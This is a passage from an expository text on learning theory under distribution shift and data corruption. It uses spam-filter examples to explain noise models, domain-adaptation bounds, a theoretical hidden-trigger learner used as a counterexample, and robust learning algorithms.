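For the disputed kind, the learner has no evidence either way, and any guess adds an average of 1.95 percentage points of error. In training, the hidden kind looks just like the other 1,001 kinds, with the same frequency and a consistent label. If the filter went against the training labels 1% of the time, its error would fall by about 0.04 points on the hidden kind and rise by about 0.92 points on the others. The best it can do is follow the labels and get the hidden kind wrong, which adds the full 4 points. The total error is about 5.95%, and it approaches 6% as the number of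 kinds grows.

This example also shows how unlabelled clean data can help. A sample of the mail in use would show that the hidden kind makes up 4% of it, not 0.09%. The sample wouldn't show the correct label, because either label is consistent with a distance of at most 4%. But the learner would now know which kinds of mail to label by coin toss. Its expected error would be 2 percentage points from the hidden kind and 1.95 from the disputed kind, just under 4% in total.

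Even if the learner knows the clean input distribution exactly, its guarantee can't be below η. In the example where x* makes up 2η of the mail, the archive already has the right mix of messages, so unlabelled data add nothing. A guarantee of η is achievable when the adversary can change only labels, because the messages in the archive are then already a clean unlabelled sample.

To reach η in general, the learner uses the unlabelled data to estimate how much corruption each rule would imply. Suppose delivery notices make up 10% of the clean mail and 14% of the archive, and a rule contradicts the archive's labels on 3% of messages, all of them work mail. If that rule were true, the adversary must have changed at least 7% of the archive, 4% to add the notices and 3% to produce the wrong labels. If the contradictions were all among the delivery notices, the wrongly labelled messages could be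 the same ones the adversary added, so the learner could conclude from this comparison only that at least 4% of the archive was changed.

For each rule, the learner takes the largest such estimate over a suitable collection of ways to divide up the mail. It then searches for a filter that disagrees with each rule by no more than that rule's estimate, plus a small margin. Such a filter exists by a second minimax argument. The estimate for the true rule is at most about η, so the filter's error is also at most about η.

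Ignoring logarithmic factors, Blanc's bound is on the order of d/α⁴ for the unlabelled sample and d/α² for the labelled one. At α = 0.01 the first expression is 10,000 times the second, although Blanc calls it slightly more. The unlabelled sample must also be uncorrupted and come from the distribution on which the company will use the filter. The 3η/2 learner runs efficiently for any class that a program can fit, but Blanc leaves open whether an algorithm that is efficient for all those classes can reach η.

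### When a coin toss is useful

A company that doesn't want its spam filter to toss coins can fix all the tosses in advance. If no single message is common, the resulting deterministic filter is almost as good. Some of the fixed answers will be wrong, but the mistakes average out over many rare messages. Blanc shows that this raises the error by at most a constant times √(p·ln(1/δ)), where p is the probability of the most common message and δ is the chance that the procedure fails. For p of one in a million and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.002.

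The gap between deterministic and randomised models therefore depends on messages that are individually common. Blanc argues that in practice there is little reason not to memorise the labels of such messages. This works if the company can get a correct label, for example by having someone check the message. Memorising the archive's labels doesn't help with x*, which either never appears there or appears with both labels equally often. Bulk spam can create this kind of message.

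Coin tosses also give little protection against a spammer who resends a message until it gets through. If a fresh toss blocks a fraudulent notice half the time, the spammer needs only two attempts on average.

The best probability also depends on the kind of noise in the data. Suppose all the mail is of one kind, and two-thirds of its training labels are "spam". If a malicious adversary inserted the messages with the other labels, the optimal learner must call this kind spam at least three-quarters of the time. If an adversary instead changed labels on existing messages, the optimal learner must call it spam at most two-thirds of the time. Blanc uses this example to prove that no single algorithm is optimal for both kinds of noise. The 3η/2 learner is still a reasonable default, because its guarantee is better than any deterministic model's under every kind of noise in the comparison.

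### Why removing data is harder to handle than adding it

When η is small and the clean inputs are unknown, malicious noise can cause an error of about η/2, compared with 3η/2 for TV noise. The extra η comes from the removed messages. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show more generally that a distribution-free learner with error τ under malicious noise can be converted into one with error about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. The conversion works because removing messages from the clean data has the same effect as changing the input distribution, which a distribution-free guarantee already allows for. They asked whether randomised predictions could reduce the extra η, and Blanc's lower bound shows that randomising can't.

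A distribution-specific learner doesn't have this protection, because the adversary can change the only distribution its guarantee covers. Blanc's learner reaches η in this setting, but with no limit on computing time. When computing time is limited, the difference between adding and removing can be much larger. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct concept classes that an efficient algorithm can learn from uniformly distributed inputs despite malicious noise at rate η. With nasty noise at rate η/r, no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on the same class, and r can be arbitrarily large.

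In their construction, part of the data encodes a secret key that the learner needs to predict everything else. A malicious adversary can only add examples that contradict the genuine ones, so the learner can identify which parts of the code are unreliable and recover the key from the rest. A nasty adversary can replace genuine examples without leaving contradictions. Because the code contains few ones, the adversary can turn them all into zeros within its corruption limit, which erases the key.

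## Distances that count only the differences that matter to the model

In the results so far, the radius limits the change in the probability of every event, including events unrelated to the filter's mistakes. For example, the new footer on every message made the total variation distance 1, but a filter that doesn't use footers would have labelled the mail exactly as before.

Ben-David and colleagues object to total variation distance for two reasons. It takes the largest difference in probability over all events, although filters of a given type can only go wrong on certain sets of messages. Also, nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples if the distributions may be arbitrary. Ben-David and colleagues replace it with a distance that depends on the class of filters in use.

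### The class-based distance

Let H be the class of filters that the learner can output. Any two filters in H, h and h′, disagree on some set of messages. The class-based distance is

the largest value of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in H.

This distance can't exceed the total variation distance, because it compares P and Q on fewer events. Papers usually double it and call the result the HΔH-divergence.

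These sets matter because a mistake is a disagreement with the true rule. If the true rule belongs to H and doesn't change, the messages that a filter gets wrong form one of these sets, so its error can rise by at most the class-based distance. But the true rule may lie outside H, or it may change between September and October. Ben-David and colleagues therefore use a compromise filter, h*, the member of H with the smallest sum of errors under P and Q. They call that sum λ. For every filter h in H,

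error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + class-based distance + λ.

The proof has three steps:

1. If h mislabels an October message, then either h* mislabels it too or the two filters disagree on it. The error of h under Q is therefore at most the error of h* under Q plus Q(h ≠ h*).
2. Q(h ≠ h*) is at most P(h ≠ h*) plus the class-based distance.
3. If h and h* disagree on a September message, one of them is wrong. So P(h ≠ h*) is at most the sum of their errors under P.

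Combining the steps gives a bound with three terms: the error of h under P, the class-based distance, and λ, which is the sum of the two errors of h*. The proof does not require the labels to stay the same.

The class-based distance can be tiny even when total variation distance is at its maximum. Suppose each message has a whole-number score from 0 to 1,999. In September every score is even, in October every score is odd, and each of a month's 1,000 possible scores has probability 0.001. The months have no score in common, so the total variation distance is 1. Let H contain the rules "spam if the score is at least t". Two such rules disagree on a run of consecutive scores, and in any run the numbers of even and odd scores differ by at most one. The class-based distance is therefore 0.001.

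If the true rule in both months is "spam if the score is at least 1,001", then λ is 0 and the error of any threshold filter rises by at most 0.001. A filter with its threshold at 1,002 reaches this limit, because it makes no errors on September's even scores and misclassifies only 1,001 among October's scores.

The advantage can disappear with a richer class. If H also contained "spam if the score is odd" and "never spam", which disagree on all of October's mail and none of September's, the class-based distance would be 1. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same effect with two intermingled samples that a linear classifier can't separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well.

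This is a serious limitation for neural networks, which can pick up almost any regular difference. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) write in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the condition seems "virtually never to be satisfied" in cases of practical interest. In their example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then tested on images where that pixel is yellow. Nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail on the new images, but the class-based distance can still reach its maximum because the network could represent a rule that depends on that pixel.

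### Estimating the distance from unlabelled mail

A company can estimate the class-based distance without labels. It takes samples of equal size from the two months and searches for the pair of filters whose disagreements best separate the two samples. This is the earlier guessing game, except that the observer can now use only sets on which two filters in H disagree. The observer's best possible accuracy is (1 + class-based distance)/2.

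If H has VC dimension d and each sample contains m messages, the lemma of Ben-David and colleagues implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true distance exceeds the measured one by at most

2√((2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m).

For threshold rules, d is 1. With 40,000 messages from each month and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.05, and lowering it to 0.01 takes about 1.3 million from each month. The formula holds for every class with the same VC dimension, so the margin it gives is larger than necessary for a class as simple as thresholds.

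For most classes, an exact search is computationally infeasible, so in practice people train an ordinary classifier to separate the samples. If that classifier misses the best separation, the measured distance is too small, and so is the resulting bound on the error. If the classifier fails to tell the two months apart, this is therefore only weak evidence that they are close.

### Why λ has to be assumed

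λ is small if some filter in H would do well in both months. Whether one exists depends on October's labels, which unlabelled mail doesn't reveal.

The two grids of scores show how large this problem can be. Suppose all of September's mail is legitimate. In one world all of October's mail is legitimate too, and in another it is all spam. Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, since no score changes its label, and the class-based distance is still 0.001. But λ is 0 in the first world and 0.999 in the second, where every threshold rule mislabels at least 999 of the 2,000 scores. As in the courier example, the learner receives the same data in both worlds, here including unlabelled October mail, so its October error is at least 50% in one of them.

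Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved results of this kind for three assumptions:

- The input distributions of P and Q are similar.
- Some filter in H has a low error on both.
- The labels don't change (covariate shift).

No learner with labelled data from P and only unlabelled data from Q is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and just one of the other two assumptions.

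With the grids, the inputs are similar but a good common filter may not exist. A good common filter can also exist when the inputs differ. Suppose all of September's mail is legitimate and scores below 10, while all of October's mail scores above 90. The rules "spam if the score is at least 50" and "never spam" both fit September perfectly. Whichever rule is true, λ is 0, but the learner can't know which one to output.

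The 2010 bound gives a guarantee when the two distributions have similar inputs and one filter does well on both, even if some labels change. So the guarantee doesn't need the third assumption, covariate shift, which is a popular one.

A small total variation distance is a much stronger form of similarity. If the labels stay the same, the earlier bound for a fixed model applies, and it contains no λ. The class-based distance is smaller and easier to estimate, but to use it, the company has to make an additional assumption that it can't check without labels.

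One common remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training data, so that a message counts for more if its kind has become more common. *Impossibility Theorems* shows that this can greatly help on one task and do great harm on another, even though the two tasks give the learner identical data. For example, suppose a company can only choose between blocking everything and blocking nothing:

- September's mail is 60% newsletters, all legitimate, and 40% advertisements, all spam. October's mail is 10% advertisements and 90% a new kind of message.
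- Without reweighting, the learner blocks nothing, because most of September's mail is legitimate.
- With reweighting, the newsletters count for nothing because they have disappeared, so the learner blocks everything.

Reweighting lowers October's error from 100% to 0% if the new messages are spam, but raises it from 10% to 90% if they are legitimate.

With labels from October, a company could find an upper limit on λ by testing one well-chosen filter on both months, because any filter's errors in the two months add up to at least λ. But a company with enough October labels for this could test its own filter on them instead. When there are only a few, Ben-David and colleagues use them in training, minimising a weighted error with weight w on the October labels and 1 − w on the September labels. For any filter in H, this weighted error differs from the October error by at most (1 − w) × (class-based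 distance + λ).

Later theory has not removed the problem. About two-thirds of the learning bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulate for this setting contain a term that can't be estimated. Even when learning is possible, it can require a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related and when some rule in a small class fits the deployment task perfectly. Most of those examples can be unlabelled deployment data, which are often much cheaper than labelled data.

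### Limiting the ratio instead of the difference

Total variation distance and the class-based distance both limit how far a probability can move up or down. A density-ratio bound instead limits how many times more likely an event can become. If no event is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, this also applies to the set of messages that the filter gets wrong, so

error under Q ≤ B × error under P.

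Suppose a mail filter has an error of 0.1% under P. If the density ratio of Q to P is at most B = 2, the filter's error under Q is at most 0.2%. If we know only that Q is within 0.02 of P in total variation, the error can reach 2.1%, about ten times as much. Yet B = 2 allows much larger shifts in total variation. For example, half of last month's mail could disappear and the other half could double, which is a distance of 0.5. In general, a ratio bound of B allows a total variation distance of up to 1 − 1/B.

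| Assumption | Bound on error under Q | Bound if error under P is 0.1% | Can Q contain new messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance at most 0.02 | error under P + 0.02 | 2.1% | Yes, up to 2% of the mail |
| Class-based distance at most 0.02 | error under P + 0.02 + λ | 2.1% + λ | Yes, any amount |
| Density ratio at most 2 | 2 × error under P | 0.2% | No |

The ratio bound is lower here because it limits how many times more likely a rare event can become. A total variation radius of 0.02 allows a one-in-a-million message to become 2% of the mail, while B = 2 allows it to become at most two in a million. In the earlier catastrophe example, a ratio of 2 would limit the expected loss under Q to about 6, whereas a total variation radius of 0.001 allowed about 1,000. The filter also makes no errors under Q on a small group of messages that it handles perfectly under P, like the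 Welsh messages.

When mistakes are common, the total-variation bound is tighter. If the error under P is 10%, the ratio bound with B = 2 allows up to 20% error under Q, while the total-variation bound with ε = 0.02 allows up to 12%. The ratio bound is tighter when the error under P is below ε/(B − 1), which is 2% here.

The main weakness of a density-ratio bound is that it excludes anything new. The courier's notice never appeared in September, so no finite B covers October. Attackers can also break the assumption easily. If a spammer finds a variant that gets past the filter and raises that variant's share of the mail from one in ten million to one in a hundred, B must be at least 100,000.

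B also has to hold for the rare failures that are hardest to observe. The company would have to look at millions of messages from each month to find out whether some kind of message has gone from one in a million to three in a million. A low value of B supports a strong claim about catastrophes only if there is a reason to believe that B holds for events nobody has seen.

### Rare events that become common

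A learner that is allowed some mistakes doesn't need a limit on the ratio for every event. Aaronson and colleagues use a weaker condition that goes back to 2012. For an accuracy α, let ρ(α) be the smallest value of P(A)/Q(A) over all events A with Q(A) at least α. If ρ(0.01) = 1/2, then anything that makes up 1% or more of October's mail (Q) had at least half that share in September (P).

The theorem assumes that the true rule is in H and stays the same, and that ρ(α) is above 0. A filter with an error of α or more under Q then has an error of at least α·ρ(α) under P, so the learner only needs enough training data to rule out errors that large under P. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes on the order of d/(α·ρ(α)) examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every filter in H that fits the whole training sample then has an error of at most α under Q. If ρ(α) = 1/2, the learner needs about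 twice as many examples as without a shift.

A total variation radius of ε gives a positive lower bound on this ratio only for events that are common enough. If Q(A) is at least α, then P(A) is at least Q(A) − ε, so ρ(α) ≥ 1 − ε/α. With ε = 0.02, this lower bound is 1/2 at α = 0.04 and 0 at α = 0.02. More data can therefore bring the guaranteed error close to 2% but not below it.

Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that ρ(α) may well be 0 in most practical cases, because the new data contain inputs that never occurred in training. To handle such cases, they assume that the true rule and the filter each depend on at most k of the n input features. The guarantee then holds if the features used by either one, at most 2k in total, have the same distribution under P and Q. A version with ρ allows this distribution to change somewhat. The other features can change in any way, even if the total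 variation distance is 1. The learner needs more data to find the relevant features, which adds a term proportional to k·log n to the VC dimension in the sample size.

New footers are harmless under this theorem if neither the true rule nor the filter depends on them. If the filter depends on them, they can cause errors even when the true rule doesn't. Suppose a message is spam exactly when the binary feature x₁ is 1, and x₂ is 0 in every September message. A filter that answers "spam" when x₁ and x₂ differ makes no mistakes in September. If x₂ is 1 in every October message, the filter misclassifies all of them, even though the distribution of x₁ hasn't changed.

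A company can inspect a simple filter to see which features it uses, but it still has to assume something about the true rule. If no rule in the class is perfect, the bound again includes λ, and the error under Q is at most (opt + λ)/r + α, where opt is the lowest error under P of any filter in the class and r is a lower bound on ρ(α) for the relevant features.

### Shifts that arrive after training

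All these bounds take Q as given, but when a company trains its filter in September, October's mail doesn't exist yet. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models this with a world that switches between calm and crisis, where the chance of switching depends only on the current state. Let π be the share of crisis data in training and p the probability that a crisis comes next, given that the present is calm. Then

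next-period error − error on the training mix = (p − π) × (crisis error − calm error).

This identity is exact for any fixed model and has the same form as the earlier formula for arriving and departing messages. Suppose large spam campaigns make up 5% of the training data, and there is a 20% chance that one comes next. If the filter mislabels 12% of messages during a campaign and 2% otherwise, its expected error rises by 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.5 percentage points.

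Crisis error and calm error differ by at most the class-based distance between the two states plus λ, whichever filter is used. Poudel also states that when the training data contain no crisis, there are pairs of states for which every learner has an excess error of at least p times the class-based distance, however large the sample. The reasoning resembles the courier argument, with the crisis as the new message. That argument guarantees only half that excess error for a randomized learner, so the general conclusion is safer to rely on than the exact constant.

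Poudel tested the theory on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, using five types of model to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day. A penalty calculated from the actual share of crisis days during use had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in error. This correlation overstates the support for the theory because both quantities contain the difference between the crisis shares in training and in use, which makes them partly correlated by construction.

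When Poudel calculated the penalty from the training period alone, the correlation was 0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero. A classifier could separate calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, but the training data did not reliably indicate how many crisis days would follow.

### When a distant training distribution is better

Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves that training on the distribution where a model will be used is not always best for learners with limited computing time. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

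In the construction, each input is a string of n bits, and each rule in the concept class has its own secret key. Without the key, no efficient learner can predict the labels of random inputs much better than by guessing. The exceptions are n special inputs whose labels are the bits of the key.

Suppose people will use the model on uniformly random inputs. If the learner trains on the same distribution, it will practically never see a special input. For n = 100, the special inputs have a total probability of 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. If it trains only on the special inputs, it soon collects the whole key and can compute every label, even though the total variation distance between its training distribution and the uniform distribution is almost 1.

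The effect depends on the limit on computing time. The class contains at most 2ⁿ rules, so a learner with unlimited time could find a good one from a moderate number of random examples. The effect also depends on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural examples of it exist.

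## Algorithms that work on one distribution and fail when trained on a nearby one

In situation (b), the company trains its filter on labelled examples of the same mail it has to sort, Q, so the courier argument no longer applies. But the company relies on a theorem about P, and that guarantee can become worthless even when Q is very close to P.

### The shift that every learner tolerates

Suppose that a learner, given m examples from P, outputs a filter with error at most α under P with probability at least 1 − δ. Now train it instead on m examples from Q, at distance ε from P. By the earlier coupling argument, this sample coincides with one from P with probability at least (1 − ε)^m, and when it does, the learner outputs the same filter. The probability that the filter's error under P exceeds α is therefore at most δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^m. The filter's error under Q is at most ε higher than its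 error under P.

With probability at least (1 − ε)^m − δ, the filter's error under Q is therefore at most α + ε. For a learner that uses 1,000 examples, the loss in success probability can be small or almost total:

| Radius ε | Largest loss in success probability |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.0% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 63.2% |
| 0.005 | 99.3% |

Training a learner on m examples from a distribution at total-variation distance ε from the intended one lowers its success probability by at most mε, so every learner tolerates a shift of order 1/m. *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2023) sets the limit at 1/(3m), which lowers the success probability by at most 1/3. This guaranteed tolerance shrinks as the learner uses more data, from about 0.0003 for 1,000 examples to 0.0000003 for a million.

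### A learner with a hidden trigger

No better limit holds for all learners. We can modify any good learner so that it reverses every answer of the finished filter if the training sample contains x₀, a nonsense message with probability 0 under P. This added instruction never runs on data from P, so the guarantee for P is unchanged.

Let Q be P with a share ε of the mail replaced by correctly labelled copies of x₀. The sample contains x₀ with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which is the largest loss that the coupling allows. Collecting more data makes the failure more likely. At ε = 0.005, x₀ triggers the reversal in 39% of samples of 100 messages, half of samples of 139, and 99.3% of samples of 1,000. If the original filter had an error of 3% under P, the reversed one has an error of at least 96.5% under Q.

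The trigger can also have a small positive probability under P. If x₀ made up one message in a billion under P, the extra instruction would lower the success probability under P by at most one in a million when the learner trains on 1,000 examples. A guarantee for P hardly restricts what a learner does with samples that P almost never produces.

The construction proves that a guarantee for P can't, on its own, rule out failure on a nearby Q. It uses a learner that probably nobody would write, so it isn't evidence that the learners people actually use are fragile.

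### The low-degree algorithm

A better test is an algorithm that researchers designed in good faith for one distribution. Suppose each message is a string of n features, each +1 or −1, and P is the uniform distribution over all such strings. Label legitimate messages +1 and spam −1. The low-degree algorithm, which Linial, Mansour and Nisan introduced to learn circuits with a fixed number of layers, works as follows:

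1. For every set of at most k features, multiply the features in the set together. The empty set gives the product 1.
2. For each product, average (label × product) over the training sample. This average is the product's coefficient.
3. To classify a new message, add up all the products, each times its coefficient, and answer with the sign of the total.

With 100 features and k = 2, there are N = 5,051 coefficients.

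The method relies on a special property of the uniform distribution: any two different products are uncorrelated. Each average therefore estimates only one coefficient of the true rule. The filter's error under P is then at most the sum of the squared errors in the estimated coefficients, plus the sum of the squares of the true coefficients that the algorithm leaves out.

Under Q, each average can move by up to 2ε, because label × product lies between −1 and +1. Together, the N coefficients can therefore increase the squared error by as much as 4Nε². With N = 5,051, this is 0.02 at ε = 0.001 but 2.02 at ε = 0.01, which is useless as a bound on an error rate because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

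This calculation shows the proof failing, not the algorithm. A small example separates the two. Suppose all mail is legitimate, and a share ε of it turns into copies of a single message whose 100 features are all +1. With unlimited data, the coefficient of the empty set is 1 and every other coefficient is ε. For a message with s more +1s than −1s, the total is

1 + ε × (s + (s² − 100)/2).

At ε = 0.01 this total is never below 0.5, so the filter makes no mistakes, even though the bound is 2.02. At ε = 0.03 the total is negative for every message with between 47 and 52 features equal to +1, so the filter blocks these messages. They make up 45% of the uniform distribution, and the filter's error under Q is 44%, although every training example was legitimate and correctly labeled. The same algorithm trained on P would have made no mistakes.

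The learner fails because its averaging formula is correct only if the products are uncorrelated. Choosing the polynomial closest to the labels would have given the constant 1. In this example, the mistakes begin at a distance of about 2/n, which is 0.2% with 1,000 features.

### Failures in the literature

The averaging algorithm is a close relative that uses only single features. It averages label × input over the sample and uses the result as the direction separating spam from legitimate mail. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, explain that bad examples can pull this average far from where it would otherwise be. Earlier work had shown that, for inputs spread uniformly in n dimensions, the algorithm reaches error α only if the share of bad examples is below α/√n.

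The dependence on n arises because clean examples point in all directions and mostly cancel. In 10,000 dimensions, an average of unit-length examples is only about 0.008 long. If 1% of the data is replaced with copies of one correctly labelled example that lies almost on the boundary between the two classes, the copies don't cancel, and they push the average sideways by 0.01. The learned direction is then about 52 degrees off, and the filter's error is 28%.

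Klivans and colleagues repair the averaging algorithm by deleting outliers. They find the direction in which the data vary most and, if the variation is suspiciously large, delete the examples that lie far out in that direction. They repeat this until the largest variation is no longer suspicious. The averaging algorithm then tolerates a share of bad examples of order α²/log(n/α), which depends only logarithmically on n.

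A learner can also fail when only the labels change. Boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost and LogitBoost combine many simple rules by minimising a convex penalty, which keeps growing as the filter becomes more confident in an answer that contradicts the label. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate their theorem of 2010 about such penalties. For any penalty of this type and any flip rate η between 0 and 1/2, there is a distribution on just three points with two properties:

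- A linear rule separates the two classes with a margin, so boosting on clean data drives the error to zero.
- If each label flips with probability η, the combination that minimises the penalty gets half of the clean distribution wrong.

The label flips put the noisy distribution over example-label pairs at total-variation distance η from the clean one. The minimiser has 50% error on the noisy distribution as well as the clean one, although the true rule's error on the noisy distribution is only η. This is situation (b) with a standard learner, and η can be as small as one in a million.

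However, the three points depend on η, so the theorem provides a distribution on which the learner fails for each flip rate, but not a single distribution on which it fails at every rate. The theorem also concerns the exact minimiser with unlimited data, so it doesn't conflict with the 1/m tolerance.

*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) provides practical evidence too. It calls AdaBoost's sensitivity to random label flips well documented and reports experiments that favour BrownBoost, an algorithm with a non-convex penalty. Malicious noise can also change the inputs. For this kind of noise, Long and Servedio show in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* that no learner that minimises a convex stand-in for the error tolerates a rate above the order of αγ, where γ is the margin. Their own non-convex algorithm tolerates more, but only by a factor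 of √log(1/γ).

Later authors have sometimes overstated the 2010 theorem. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects their summaries, including a claim that every method based on a convex loss is unsuited to random label noise. The averaging algorithm is a counterexample. It minimises a convex loss that can be negative, a case the theorem excludes. Random flips at rate η only shorten its average by a factor of 1 − 2η without changing the direction, so the filter stays the same.

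That immunity doesn't guarantee low error. Long and Servedio give another three-point distribution on which the averaging algorithm has 50% error even without noise, so noise can't make it worse. The algorithm can also fail on inputs where it otherwise works well if flips are more frequent for some inputs than for others. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) proves that, with such uneven noise, the algorithm can't always get arbitrarily close to the best possible error, even on Gaussian inputs.

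The distance between P and Q doesn't determine whether a learner fails. For example, averaging can work when 20% of labels are flipped at random but fail when 1% of the inputs are extreme.

### Algorithms whose guarantee covers the neighbourhood

Some learners come with a proof for every distribution near P. For the circuits that the low-degree algorithm was built to learn, finding one that tolerates corrupted inputs took three decades. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Constant-Depth Circuits in Malicious Noise Models*, remove outliers before fitting a polynomial:

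1. Draw a clean reference sample from the uniform distribution, which is possible because P is known.
2. Search for a low-degree polynomial that is never negative on either sample and has a small average on the reference sample but a large one on the training data.
3. Delete the training examples on which this polynomial is unusually large, and repeat until no such polynomial exists.

A flood of identical messages would produce a polynomial of this kind. The proof shows that, with high probability, the procedure deletes at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones. It requires each rule in the concept class to have two low-degree polynomials, one never below the rule and one never above it, whose average gap under P is small.

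The error under P is at most 2ε plus a small term, so the error under Q is at most 3ε plus that term. At ε = 0.03, the bound under Q is about 9%, compared with 44% for the original algorithm in the flood example. The running time is essentially unchanged.

For other combinations of class and distribution, the known guarantees can be much weaker. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) gives a way to estimate low-degree averages from corrupted data and, for linear rules on Gaussian inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is proportional to the noise rate. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for learning linear rules on bit strings from corrupted data. Its guaranteed error is a power of the noise rate. When only labels are corrupted,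 their proof gives the power 1/25, which they say may be improvable. Leaving constant factors aside, a guaranteed error of 10% would then require a noise rate of 10⁻²⁵, so a company couldn't use the result to certify a filter.

### Testing the filter on held-out mail

In situation (b), the company has labelled examples from Q. It can train on some of them and count the finished filter's mistakes on the rest. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 held-out messages are enough to estimate the filter's error rate under Q to within 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

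Testing on held-out messages works for any learner, including the one with the hidden trigger, because the filter is fixed before the test. The test requires no radius and no theorem about P. In the flood example, it would show an error of about 44%.

If a test reveals a bad filter, one remedy is to train several filters on separate samples and keep the one that does best on the held-out mail. Blanc and colleagues used this standard method in 2023 to raise a learner's success probability.

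How well rerunning the learner on fresh samples works depends on how the learner fails. Suppose ε = 0.005. If the trigger learner needs only 100 examples, ten runs have a 99.99% chance of including at least one whose sample lacks x₀. If it needs 1,000 examples, a single run avoids x₀ with probability 0.67%, and a 99% chance of one clean sample takes about 690 runs, or 690,000 examples. Testing that many filters takes comparatively little data. With 10,000 held-out messages, the margin of error grows only from 1.4 points for one filter to 2.3 points for all 690 at once.

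Rerunning the low-degree algorithm doesn't help in the flood example. Any sample large enough to estimate the coefficients well contains the flood, so every run produces nearly the same bad filter. The company needs a different way to generate candidates.

### Lifting a learner from simple distributions to mixtures

Blanc and colleagues found one in their 2025 distributional-lifting theorem, which starts from a learner that works on a family of simple distributions. Suppose a learner works whenever the words in a message are independent. The words in the company's mail aren't independent overall, but suppose they are within each of four groups, defined by whether a message comes from a customer and whether it has an attachment. The mail is then a mixture of four simple distributions. A decision tree with two yes-or-no questions can separate them, but the company doesn't know which two questions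 to use.

In general, the theorem assumes that some tree with d questions on each path splits Q into parts that all belong to the simple family. The family must also stay simple when someone fixes a feature, as independence does. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Draw a training sample and a separate held-out sample from Q.
2. For every choice of d features and every combination of their values, run the base learner on the matching training messages and store the resulting filter.
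3. Find the tree whose stored filters make the fewest mistakes on the held-out sample. The algorithm does this recursively: for each possible first question, it finds the best subtree for either answer, and then it keeps the best first question.
4. Output that tree, with a stored filter at the end of each path.

Many of the filters from step 2 may be useless, but the proof needs only one good tree. In the correct tree, every part belongs to the simple family, so the base learner reaches expected error α on each part that has enough examples. Parts with too few examples are rare, and together they add at most another α. The correct tree's expected error is therefore at most 2α.

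The held-out sample is large enough that, on average, every tree's measured error is within α of its true error. The correct tree's measured error is then at most 3α. The winning tree's measured error is no higher, so its true error is at most 4α. For example, if the base learner has 1% error, the lifted learner has at most 4%.

There are at most n^(2^d) trees, and this number determines the size of the held-out sample. With n = 100 features, α = 0.01 and a base learner that uses m examples, the explicit bounds in the proof give the following costs:

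| Depth d | Parts | Runs of the base learner | Training examples | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 19,800 | 800m | 96,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.4 billion | 6,400m | 740,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 204,800m | 24 million |

The data requirement grows in proportion to 2^d and the running time as n^O(d), so running time becomes the limit before data does. Adding features requires little extra data. At depth 2, going from 100 features to 10,000 only doubles the held-out sample.

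The 2023 method used the 1/m tolerance directly. It first learned how Q splits into nearly uniform parts, accurately enough that the parts were, on average, within the base learner's tolerance, and then ran the learner on each part. For most distributions, this required an unusual kind of access, in which the learner fixes some features and draws fresh messages that match them. The 2025 paper proves that ordinary random examples aren't enough to learn the split. Its own method avoids this problem by searching for a tree that gives an accurate filter, whether or not the tree describes the mail correctly.

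Real mail will rarely be an exact mixture of simple distributions, so we also need a bound for when Q is only within ε of one. Suppose the base learner is robust, meaning its error under the reference distribution is at most cε plus a small term. The lifted learner's error under the exact mixture is then at most (2c + 2)ε plus a small term. The factor of 2 appears because the shift can be concentrated in some parts of the tree, and the average distance within the parts can reach 2ε. Under Q itself, where the held-out messages come from, the same argument gives (2c + 1)ε, which is 5% for c = 2 and ε = 0.01. For a learner with no robustness beyond the 1/m tolerance, c is about 3m, and the bound is useful only if ε is far below 1/m.

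Checking from samples whether Q is close to such a mixture can be extremely resource-intensive. If Q isn't close to one, the company is no longer guaranteed a low error, but the held-out result for the chosen tree is still accurate to within its margin, because the margin depends only on the number of trees. If the error rate were high, the company would see that and could reject the filter.

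## When every algorithm must err on some nearby distribution

For some concept classes, a company whose low-degree algorithm fails on Q has no better algorithm to switch to. A trivial filter can have zero error under P, yet every learner has an error of order ε under some Q at distance ε from P. The learner trains on correctly labelled examples from Q itself, so missing or corrupted labels do not cause this error.

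### A million serial numbers

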